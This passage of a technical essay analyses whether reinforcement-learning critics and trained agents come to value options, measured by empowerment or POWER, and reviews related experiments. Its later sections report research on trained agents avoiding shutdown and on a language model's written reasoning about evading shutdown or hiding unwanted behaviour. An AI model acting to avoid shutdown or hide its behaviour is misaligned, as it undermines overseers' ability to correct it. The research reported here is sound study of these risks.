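| With reachable volume, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone with c = 1 also spent over 72 percent less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle. In a maze with a short narrow path and a longer wide one, the agent with only the task reward took the narrow path and collided more often, while the agent with the combined reward took the wide path.

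On 100 layouts, the difference between 82 and 89 percent could be chance, but a difference as large as 82 to 99 is very unlikely to be. The experiment did not include an agent with a simple penalty for flying close to walls, which might have produced the same gain without empowerment. The task also suits empowerment unusually well. Collision is the main danger, so room to manoeuvre helps the vehicle reach almost any target. The designers also counted only the vehicle's own reachable positions, so it could not increase its empowerment by controlling irrelevant things such as switches.

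## What a critic trained only on task reward should learn

Most agents receive only a task reward, with no bonus for control or coverage. Training moves their critic's output toward a known target, so we can work out in advance whether a measure of options would appear in that output. This depends on the returns the agent's policy collects and the information the critic receives.

The antechamber calculations below are new and derived from textbook facts about averages and squared errors; published results are attributed to their sources. The building has three antechambers, with 1, 4 and 32 buttons, and each of the 37 buttons leads to its own room. With γ = 0.9, an antechamber is worth nine times the reward of the room the agent will enter. Dividing the critic's outputs by nine puts them on the same scale as POWER.

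### One fixed task

Suppose the rooms' rewards stay the same throughout training and the critic's input identifies each antechamber. The room behind the single button gives 0.95, the best of the four rooms gives 0.9, and the best of the 32 gives 0.7. Once the policy has found these rooms, a critic with enough capacity converges to these values for the three antechambers. It ranks antechambers with fewer buttons higher, which is correct for this task.

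Adding a button that leads to a new room always raises empowerment, but it raises the maximum over actions in Bellman's equation only if the new room is better than all the others. If the rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in five for a fifth button and one in 33 for a thirty-third.

With random rewards, reversals like this one are uncommon. The room behind the single button has a 1/33 chance of beating all 32 others, and the best of the four has a 4/36, or 1/9, chance. In a building with hundreds of antechambers of each size, an accurate critic's outputs would therefore average about 0.5 for one button, 0.8 for four and 0.97 for 32. They would correlate with the number of buttons even if the critic had learned only individual values, so such a correlation is weak evidence that the critic measures options. Adding a button that leads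 to a worthless room is a better test, because it adds an option without changing the correct output for a fixed task.

These figures assume that the policy has found the best room in each antechamber. While the agent still presses buttons at random, the critic's target is the average value of an antechamber's rooms. If the agent has tried only three buttons in the 32-button antechamber and settled on the best of those, that antechamber is worth 3/4 on average, less than the one with four buttons.

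The other assumption is that the critic can treat each antechamber separately. This assumption fails if the network is too small to store every value, and for any antechamber the agent did not meet in training. The critic's output then has to depend on features that different antechambers can share, such as the number of buttons.

### Situations that look alike to the critic

Let x be the critic's input, v its output and G the return that actually follows. The average squared error for that input is

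average of (G − v)² = variance of G + (average of G − v)²

where the averages and the variance cover all the occasions on which the critic received x. The critic can change only the last term, which is zero when v equals the average return. If three antechambers with four buttons give the critic the same input, and their best rooms give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the output that minimizes the error is 0.8.

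Now suppose the building has many antechambers of each size, with uniform random rewards, and the critic can distinguish them only by their number of buttons. If the policy always picks the best room, the average return for k buttons is k/(k + 1), which is the POWER of an antechamber under uniform rewards. The critic should learn this value even though the designer specified only a task reward and a squared error. This average is also the best prediction for a new antechamber with k buttons, although a real network may generalize differently.

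The result holds only if the policy uses information that the critic does not. Suppose the buttons are labeled with the rooms' rewards. If the actor uses the labels but the critic's network is too small to do so, the average is k/(k + 1). If neither uses them, the agent chooses a button without regard to reward, and the average is 1/2 for every k. A critic that fully uses the labels learns the individual values, as in the previous case.

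The learned values also depend on the loss. A critic trained on absolute errors converges to the median return. With uniform rewards, the medians for the three antechamber sizes are 0.5, 0.841 and 0.979, close to the means. But if only one of the 37 rooms has a reward, the medians are 0, 0 and 1, so the critic would assign the same value to an antechamber with four buttons as to one with a single button.

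A more serious limit is that the argument about averages applies directly only to a critic trained on complete returns, also called Monte Carlo targets. Most critics instead learn using their own estimate of a later state's value, which is called *bootstrapping*. A setting called λ (unrelated to the weight on horizons in earlier sections) ranges from one-step bootstrapping at 0 to complete returns at 1. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) shows that when different states look alike to the learner, the resulting values can depend on λ. In its maze experiments, the difference between values at different λ settings was zero when the learner could observe everything, and grew as more states became indistinguishable.

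The antechambers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the critic receives the number of buttons while the agent is in an antechamber, but can't tell the rooms apart. The agent starts equally often in each size of antechamber and always picks the best room.

| Training target | 1 button | 4 buttons | 32 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete returns (λ = 1) | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.970 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.9) | 0.635 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
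| One-step bootstrapping (λ = 0) | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.757 |

With one-step bootstrapping, the advantage of having options disappears, because the critic has a single estimate for all rooms, the average over every room the agent enters, and each antechamber inherits that estimate. If the critic can recognize how good a room is after the agent enters it, the bottom row becomes the same as the top one. A bootstrapping critic therefore learns POWER here only if it lacks information about the rooms before the button press and has it afterwards.

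### Goals that change between episodes

Training on changing goals can create this order of events. Suppose every episode draws new rewards for the rooms. The agent starts at the door of a randomly chosen antechamber and finds a list of the rewards only once it is inside. At the door, the actor and the critic have no information about which room will be best. Ignoring the discount for the extra step, the correct estimate for a policy that always picks the best room is k/(k + 1). This estimate is an average because the rewards can't be observed yet, so a larger network would give the same answer.

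In general, the target for a state s from which the agent has yet to learn its goal is

target(s) = average over R of [ return from s under π_R ]

where R is the reward function and π_R is the policy the agent follows once it knows R. After the usual corrections for the starting state and the discount factor, this is the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for agents that don't know the best policy, taken over the goals used in training. If the agent picks the best room in half of the episodes and presses at random in the others, the targets are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.735.

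The phrase "over the goals used in training" carries a good deal of weight. Here are the targets for a policy that always picks the best room, under different sets of goals:

| Goals in training | 1 button | 4 buttons | 32 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.970 |
| One of the 37 rooms pays, all equally likely | 0.027 | 0.108 | 0.865 |
| The single button's room pays in 90 percent of episodes, another room in the rest | 0.900 | 0.011 | 0.089 |

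In the last row, the critic ranks the antechamber with one button far above the others. This estimate is accurate for the goals used in training but is a poor guide to any wider range of goals.

Many multi-task agents know their goal from the beginning, so their critics don't average over tasks. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses a common formulation in which the tasks share the same transitions but have different rewards. The agent learns its task before the episode starts, and the value function takes the task as an extra input. For every task, such a critic learns the reward of the best room, just as it would for a single fixed task. *VaDar* (2026) describes two ways to build a critic like this. The network can receive the goal as an input, or it can use a shared body to predict a separate value for each subgoal. Averaging these separate values would give something close to POWER over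 those subgoals, but the critic doesn't compute that average itself.

One can also give the goal to the actor but not to the critic. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) warns about bootstrapping in this case. A policy can do without the goal, though it performs somewhat worse, but a bootstrapped value function needs the goal, or the whole history if the goal is hidden. The problem appears when antechambers share rooms. Suppose one antechamber has a button for room A only, another has buttons for rooms A, B, C and D, and the agent starts equally often in each. Training the critic on complete returns gives the usual values of 0.5 and 0.8. But a critic without the goal has only one estimate for room A, 0.56, which averages visits where the agent had no alternative with visits where it chose A because A was best. One-step bootstrapping then gives 0.56 for the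 first antechamber and 0.74 for the second, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.18.

Selection can remove the gap entirely, even with complete returns. Suppose the agent in the building with 37 separate rooms starts in a corridor from which it can enter any antechamber. The actor knows all the rewards at the outset, while the critic receives only the agent's position. The agent enters the antechamber with one button only when that antechamber's single room is the best of the 37. The best of 37 uniform draws averages 37/38, or 0.974, whichever antechamber leads to it. The critic's target is therefore 0.974 in all three antechambers, and having more buttons only makes the agent visit an antechamber more often. It enters the largest in 32 of every 37 episodes on average. A critic averages over the goals that bring the agent to a state, and this matches the average in the definition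 of POWER only if the goal doesn't affect where the agent is.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) analyses a related mismatch, in which the critic receives the true state of the environment but not the history that the policy relies on. The paper shows that a value for the state alone is generally not well defined and, when it is, usually biases training. An average over all the histories that could have led to a state is a poor estimate of the value for the history that did. Designers therefore have good reasons to give the critic whatever the actor knows, so revealing goals late is a more natural way to make the critic learn an average than withholding information from it.

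### A policy that ignores the goal

The average over goals rewards options only if the agent acts on its goal. Suppose the policy π is the same for every reward function. A value is a sum of rewards weighted by state occupancy, and the occupancy now doesn't depend on R, so

average over R of [ value of π under R ] = value of π under the average reward

Every room has an average reward of 1/2, so the target is 1/2 with one, four or 32 buttons, whichever button the policy presses. The options add the difference between the average of the best room's reward and the highest average reward of any room. With k buttons, this is k/(k + 1) − 1/2, or 0, 0.30 and 0.47 for the three sizes.

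An agent that never learns its goal is in this position, and so is one at the start of training whose actor has not yet learned to use the list of rewards. Any sensitivity to the number of buttons should therefore appear in the critic's target only as the actor improves. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes how well an agent reaches a goal when it tries to from how well one given policy happens to serve that goal. Averaging the first over goals gives a quantity like POWER. A researcher who evaluates one policy on many goals is averaging the second, and so also gets 1/2 in every antechamber.

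None of the targets so far contains channel capacity. They consist of rewards, discount factors and the probabilities of what the agent actually does, whereas capacity involves logarithms of probabilities and a test signal that no agent has to send. Adding a fifth button that leads to a room with no reward under any training goal raises the empowerment of the second antechamber from 2 to 2.32 bits but does not change the target. Doubling all the rewards doubles the target without changing empowerment. Empowerment and the target can still rank states in the same order. With Gumbel rewards, the target even grows with the logarithm of k, but that logarithm comes from the distribution of the rewards.

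### Entropy in the training target

Some widely used agents do have a logarithm in their target, because their designers add a bonus for unpredictable actions to the task reward. The bonus helps the agent explore and keeps it from settling too early on one way of acting. It is the action part of the path entropy in the maximum occupancy principle, with a weight α that sets how much it counts relative to the task reward.

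Whether the critic's predictions include the bonus depends on the algorithm. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) distinguishes an entropy cost from an entropy reward. A3C, A2C and MPO use entropy only as a cost when they update the policy, so their critics predict only task reward. Soft actor-critic also adds entropy to the rewards that its critic predicts. The derivation below applies only to critics whose predicted rewards include entropy.

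Let Q(a) be the value of taking action a in some state, including any later bonuses. The agent chooses its action probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a)

To find the maximum, define another set of probabilities, p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions. Rearranging gives Q(a) = α ln p(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

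α ln Z − α D(π ‖ p)

with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. The divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = p, and the *soft value* of the state is

V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) prove the corresponding result for continuous actions, with an integral replacing the sum. They also show that soft values satisfy their own form of Bellman's equation, and that the formula approaches the ordinary maximum as α shrinks to zero.

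If there are no rewards and the agent can only wait in the rooms, every Q(a) is zero and V = α ln k. With α = 1, the three antechambers have values of 0, 1.39 and 3.47 nats, or 0, 2 and 5 bits. These values equal their empowerments, even though the critic was trained without any reward for control.

The soft value matches empowerment only if every button leads to a different room, because duplicate buttons raise the soft value but not empowerment. With no rewards and no discounting, exp(V/α) for a state is the sum of exp(V/α) over the states its actions lead to. The number of action sequences from a state follows the same rule, because it is the sum of the numbers of sequences that begin with each action. For a fixed number of steps, the soft value is therefore α times the logarithm of the number of action sequences. On the open grid with α = 1, it equals the empowerment over whole trajectories,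 which is much higher than the empowerment over final cells.

With rewards, the soft value mostly counts options that are nearly as good as the best. In the antechamber whose rooms give 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the buttons are worth 1.8, 8.1, 4.5 and 3.6 before any rescaling. With α = 1, the soft value is 8.14, only 0.04 above the ordinary optimal value. Four rooms of 0.9 would give 9.49. With α = 10, the bonus dominates, and 10 ln 4 accounts for 13.9 of the original antechamber's value of 18.6. Soft actor-critic usually lowers α during training, so the number of paths tends to affect the critic less as the policy becomes more deterministic.

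### Removing duplicate paths

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same problem with duplicates. In their simplest example, two of three actions lead to one state and the third leads to another. Choosing all three equally often maximizes the entropy of the actions but sends the agent to the first state twice as often as to the second. Baram et al. propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, and prove that in a deterministic world the two entropies are equal if no two actions lead to the same next state.

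They also split next-state entropy into the part due to chance and the part explained by the agent's actions, as the formula for empowerment does, and focus on the second part. Averaged over the policy's actions, this second part is the same mutual-information term that Leibfried and colleagues add to the task reward. Correcting action entropy for duplicates and noise therefore leads to one-step empowerment under the current policy, but only because the designer has changed the reward.

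Duplicate routes cause the same problem over several steps. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds molecules by adding fragments one at a time. It can build one of three molecules in two orders and the other two in only one. If all three have the same score, a policy trained with an entropy bonus makes the first molecule in half of its runs and each of the others in a quarter. This bias does not occur when every outcome has exactly one path, as when a program writes text from left to right.

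The remedy comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. The remedy assigns each state a probability for every state the agent could have come from. At each step, it adds α times the logarithm of the actual previous state's probability to the reward. For a molecule with two equally likely predecessors, this reduces the reward for the last step by α ln 2. Deleu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then chooses each outcome with probability proportional to its reward, however many paths lead to it. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses the same equivalence with both α and γ set to 1.

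The correction also changes the critic. According to *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023), the best possible soft value at the start is the logarithm of the outcomes' total reward. If every outcome has a reward of 1, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For the three molecules it is 1.58 bits, which equals two-step empowerment, while the uncorrected soft value is 2 bits. So training on entropy and outcome rewards with this correction can make a critic output empowerment at the starting state of a deterministic world.

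Empowerment and the corrected soft value differ at the intermediate states. The program can finish two different molecules from either half-built one, so empowerment is 1 bit. The corrected soft value is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, because one of the finished molecules can be reached from both half-built ones and contributes only half its weight to each. The critic learns how much of the total reward flows through a state, which is less than the reward reachable from that state whenever other routes lead to the same molecules.

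### When soft values point the wrong way

Soft values can also conflict with both task value and control. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent first moves to a good or a bad state and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers within 0.1 of zero earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. With α = 1, the soft value is about −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. The bad state scores higher because only a tenth of the range is usable in the good state, and the entropy bonus for choosing freely among equally poor actions outweighs the better reward. Yet the good state is better for the task, and it has 1 bit of empowerment while the bad state has 0, because the agent's choice affects the outcome only in the good state.

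When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this problem, it settled on the bad state. A separate network that learned the values without the entropy term correctly favoured the good one. PPO, whose critic predicts only task reward, also learned to choose the good state. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding suitably designed states can steer the soft-optimal policy anywhere without changing the truly optimal policy. More exploration would not help, because the error remains after training converges.

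Yu and colleagues found a related effect in tasks that can end early. In a chain of five positions, the agent receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the end. A random action earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 when α is 0.2, so the agent gains about 0.09 for each step it wanders and nothing for finishing. Soft actor-critic with this fixed α hardly made progress. In a walking task, it learned to do the splits and stay put, which prolonged the episode and let it collect more bonuses. Across their experiments, using entropy in the policy update but not in the critic's target worked about as well as using it in both, or better.

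With continuous actions, the entropy bonus depends on units. The largest possible entropy for a number between −1 and 1 is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the designer rescales the same control to run from −0.1 to 0.1, the maximum becomes ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats, and the bonus turns into a penalty. Empowerment and POWER don't change, because the agent can still bring about the same results.

### Features that many predictions share

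A critic's earlier layers may hold information about what the agent can reach even if its final output contains no measure of options. In most deep networks, the last layer computes a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers the earlier layers derive from the observation. Several outputs can share these features, each using its own set of weights, called a head. Researchers often add heads that predict something other than the task's return, because these auxiliary tasks tend to improve the features.

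Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse heads that predict the returns of randomly generated reward functions. They assume a fixed policy, head weights that stay at their random initial values, and a number of heads that grows without limit. The features then converge to

Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹ Z

P is the table of transition probabilities between states under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and Z is a table of random numbers with one row per state. The inverse matrix gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state, so each feature is the value function of a random reward. Lyle and Rowland also prove that the main directions of the inverse matrix are the best small set of features for predicting the value of an unknown reward, if each state's reward is an independent Gaussian draw. Like POWER, this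 result involves an average over many possible rewards, so it looks like a way to arrive at POWER.

The policy in the theorem is fixed, however, and the antechambers show what that costs. Suppose the policy presses buttons at random and the random rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Leaving aside the antechamber's own reward, each feature is nine times the average reward of the rooms that the agent might enter. Averaging over more rooms makes the feature smaller:

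| Antechamber | Typical size of a feature | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button, one room | 9.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 32 buttons, all for one room | 9.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 32 buttons, 32 rooms | 1.6 | 5 | 0.970 |
| One button, a random one of 32 rooms | 1.6 | 0 | 0.500 |

Duplicate buttons don't inflate the features. But the features are the same for 32 buttons pressed at random as for one button with 32 random results, because P is the same in both cases. No calculation on the features could therefore recover empowerment or POWER. The features also depend on the policy, because they describe only where it goes, while empowerment and POWER concern everywhere the agent could go. If the policy always pressed the same one of the 32 buttons, the typical size in the third row would be 9.0.

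*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by making a separate prediction for each action. Its auxiliary tasks are to predict how much time the agent would spend in some set of states if it took a given action now and acted at random afterwards. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, the best features span the main directions of the full table of such visits. Separate predictions for each button do distinguish the last two rows of the table. Taking the value of the best button for each auxiliary reward and averaging these values would give k/(k + 1) in an antechamber with uniform rewards. But the training doesn't do this calculation, and it would work for only one decision. From the corridor, every antechamber would still be worth 1/2, because the predictions assume random presses after the first move.

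Farebrother and colleagues train a linear layer on the game's reward to turn the features into values. On several Atari games, this matched DQN, a standard agent, with only about four million interactions involving the reward. This is good evidence that the features are useful for many predictions. But a representation that lets a simple layer learn the value of any one task is different from a single number measuring how many tasks a state would help with.

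The theory also does not fully match practice. Farebrother and colleagues got the best results from 10 or fewer auxiliary tasks with their smallest networks and from 50 to 100 with their largest, rather than from as many as possible. When Lyle and Rowland let the head weights change in a related set-up, the features learned in a gridworld first varied smoothly across the space and later became jagged. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) shows that bootstrapping and complete returns generally lead to different features, though they lead to the same ones in worlds where each move is as likely as its reverse. In a loop of three states, two bootstrapped features never converge.

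For a critic with only a task reward, the case for such features is weaker still. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, point out that the policy improves during training, so the critic must learn a series of value functions even on a single task. They argue that deep networks tend to fit their features too closely to the current value function, and they approximately doubled an agent's average score on Atari games by having it also predict the values of earlier policies. Those predictions all concern the same reward, so they don't push the critic to represent rooms where the task never gives any. Lyle and Rowland add that if rewards are rare, a critic trained alone may learn head weights close to zero, after which its features barely change.

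## What experiments show about trained agents and their critics

The claim that training makes agents value options could mean that capable agents have more empowerment, that trained policies seek options, or that critics contain a measure of options. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. An agent that can reach any of 32 rooms when instructed has a lot of control, but it may go straight to the named room without looking for a position with more doors, and its critic may predict only the reward in that room. Likewise, an agent could learn to pick up every key it sees without its critic estimating how many doors the keys open.

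### Do capable agents have more empowerment?

Agents built on language models act by writing text and get text back, and the same situation can appear in many different wordings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator for this setting called EELMA. It measures effective empowerment, the control an agent does exert, as the average over visited states s of

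I(A ; S₊ | s)

Here A is the agent's next action and S₊ is the state a random number of steps later. The measure uses the agent's own action probabilities, so an agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however good that action was. The agents' instructions contained many different goals, so they acted in varied ways, but the estimator never received the goals or the rewards.

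EELMA uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same grid position get similar numbers. It then trains two contrastive classifiers to identify the true later observation, one using only the present observation and the other also using the action. The average difference between their scores is the estimate of empowerment.

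Song and colleagues checked the estimator, EELMA, in two small games, a gridworld with boxes and the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. When a language model reworded the gridworld observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. The results are inconsistent for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. In one comparison, EELMA's typical error was 0.127 bits, but in another, its average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true average was 0.295.

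In both games, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. WebArena is a benchmark of copied websites on which agents carry out errands, and τ-bench tests customer-service agents that use software tools. Song and colleagues compared four models in four WebArena domains, and three sizes of one model in two τ-bench domains. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward:

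| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of visited states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that are distinct | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment does best in both columns, but the samples are very small. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items have a correlation of 0.39 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The chance is about the same for a correlation of 0.71 or stronger with six items. The points also aren't independent, because the same models appear in every domain.

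The τ-bench figure combines two opposite results. In the airline domain, larger models had both more empowerment and more reward. In the retail domain, where the models solved only 3 to 7 percent of tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment. They made up varied invalid tool calls and got varied error messages back, which counts as control over what happens next. Much of the pooled correlation therefore comes from the gap between the two domains.

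WebArena has similar exceptions. Empowerment had no clear relation to reward in the shopping tasks, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In the Reddit tasks, one model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40 percent of its runs, which raised its empowerment without helping it with the task. Song and colleagues expected empowerment to correlate with reward because of a theory that assumes rewards are uniform over all states. Under that assumption, control over error messages or outside websites would be valuable, but these benchmarks don't reward it.

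Even a strong correlation wouldn't show what the agents value. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure also gives a sense of the estimator's error. Logging in increased the agent's control, but the task also required it, and an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have produced the same score. Song and colleagues propose the measure as a way to screen for influential actions, and say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power.

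### Do trained policies seek options?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that seems at first to show an agent gathering options. The agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and gave a reward, while picking up a key gave none. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

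An agent that valued keys for the chests they could open would stop collecting them once it had enough, because a surplus key opens nothing. The behaviour better fits an agent that learned the simpler rule of going for keys, which worked well in training because keys were scarce and every one could open a chest.

More varied training can correct the rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a newer version in which most training levels had three keys and ten chests. Standard training produced the same mistake until about a tenth of the levels had ten keys and three chests. Training that focused on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score often helped with fewer ten-key levels. This method was less reliable here than in their other mazes because the best possible score was hard to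 estimate.

Language models can make a related mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent picked up a key in 17 percent of runs although the key had no use. It suggests this happened because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such preferences form. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score, like a chess rating, and predicted that the agent would usually choose the object with the higher score. The prediction was correct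 for 89.7 percent of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never trained on.

The preferences depended on the agents' training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and training raises the weights until the goal object reaches a fixed value. If an agent is trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, redness already supplies part of that value, so the weight on the cross shape rises less than it otherwise would.

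Reaching any of these objects ended the episode, so none offered more options than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents seek options, but it suggests that an agent that learned to collect keys for one task might keep collecting them in the next. The evidence comes from one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

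Krakovna and Kramar (2023) predict option-seeking more directly, with a theoretical argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider a trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping the rewards of two such states turns one goal in the set into another.

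Suppose shutting down is optimal for one of these goals, and the agent could reach any of n states that it can keep returning to if it stays on. The shutdown state then has a higher reward than each of those n states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes staying on optimal. Each goal for which shutdown is optimal therefore has n counterparts for which staying on is optimal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 80 percent when there are four such states.

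The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Brown and Young's results count against the assumption that goals are chosen at random. Their agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects depended on features those objects shared with the training goals, so the rewards of new states weren't freely interchangeable. The 80 percent figure is a share of possible goals, and the chance that a particular trained agent avoids shutdown could be much higher or lower.

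Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for related behaviour in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Its reinforcement learning rewarded results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers tested the final model and 15 earlier copies on 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning. The share of answers that did rose from 25.0 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning to 38.2 percent just before reinforcement learning. It peaked at 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8 percent.

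The overall decline is fairly well supported, since 13 prompts changed from a positive to a negative result and only three changed the other way. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on 55 percent of the answers at that point. The experiment also measured only what the model wrote about evading shutdown, not whether it would choose actions that keep options open.

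None of these experiments included a direct test, in which an agent would choose between two routes with the same task reward, one of which leaves it with more options.

### What critics respond to

No published study appears to have compared the output or internal features of a task-trained critic with empowerment, the number of reachable states or power-averaged value. Leibfried and colleagues compared gridworld values for empowerment and task reward, but they calculated those values exactly rather than taking them from a learned critic.

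Langosco and colleagues examined a learned critic in the game CoinRun. The agent got its reward from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. The critic's output was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's output was highest just in front of the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different things from the same reward, so even if a policy clearly sought options, that wouldn't prove that its critic measured them.

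*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined a critic in a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the critic's output. The probes probably worked by indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since this count almost fully determined the value. The critic therefore seems to have tracked the length of the agent's route. Options matter in Sokoban, since a box pushed into a corner can't come out again, but they appear to add little to the critic's prediction.

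The closest evidence for a measure of options comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Part of its network predicts the result of the game from the current position, so it is similar to a critic trained on complete returns. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these predictions from human chess concepts at different stages of training. Early in training, the most important concept was material (the pieces each side has left). King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Mobility here compares how freely each side's pieces can move, and it resembles the Othello mobility that Klyubin and colleagues gave as a precedent for empowerment.

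But mobility also helps a player win, so accurate predictions of the result should correlate with it, just as accurate values for antechambers correlate with the number of buttons. McGrath and colleagues note that their method finds correlations, not causes. The score is also relative to the opponent, so unlike empowerment, it can be the same for a position where both sides have many moves and one where both have few.

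### A proposed test

A proposed experiment to separate these possibilities would independently vary the numbers of rooms, duplicate buttons and worthless toggles in the building with antechambers. The toggles are lamps that the agent can set to on or off as it presses a button. They stay as set, and no task reward depends on them. Three lamps have eight settings, so four buttons with three lamps give 32 possible actions, as many as 32 buttons without lamps.

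In every test antechamber, the best room gives a reward of 0.8, and labels on the buttons show the critic what each room gives. The table shows what the critic's output should follow under each hypothesis, with task return on the same scale as POWER:

| If the critic tracks | 4 rooms, 4 buttons | 32 rooms, 32 buttons | 4 rooms, 32 buttons | 4 rooms, 4 buttons, 3 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task return | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
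| POWER, uniform rewards for rooms | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Empowerment, lamps visible (bits) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Empowerment, lamps hidden (bits) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of actions (bits) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Empowerment here equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states, because nothing is random. A critic that tracked novelty would give all four antechambers the same output after equal numbers of visits, and that output would fall with more visits.

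POWER and empowerment with the lamps hidden rank the four antechambers in the same order. Adding an antechamber with one room helps to distinguish the two measures, because going from one room to four raises POWER more than going from four to 32 does, but raises empowerment less.

What the critic learned before the test also matters. One group of agents would train on antechambers with independent uniform rewards, where the best reward is usually higher when there are more rooms. A control group would train on antechambers where the number of rooms is unrelated to the best reward, and a reversed group on antechambers where more rooms go with a lower best reward. In all three groups, duplicate buttons and lamps would be unrelated to reward.

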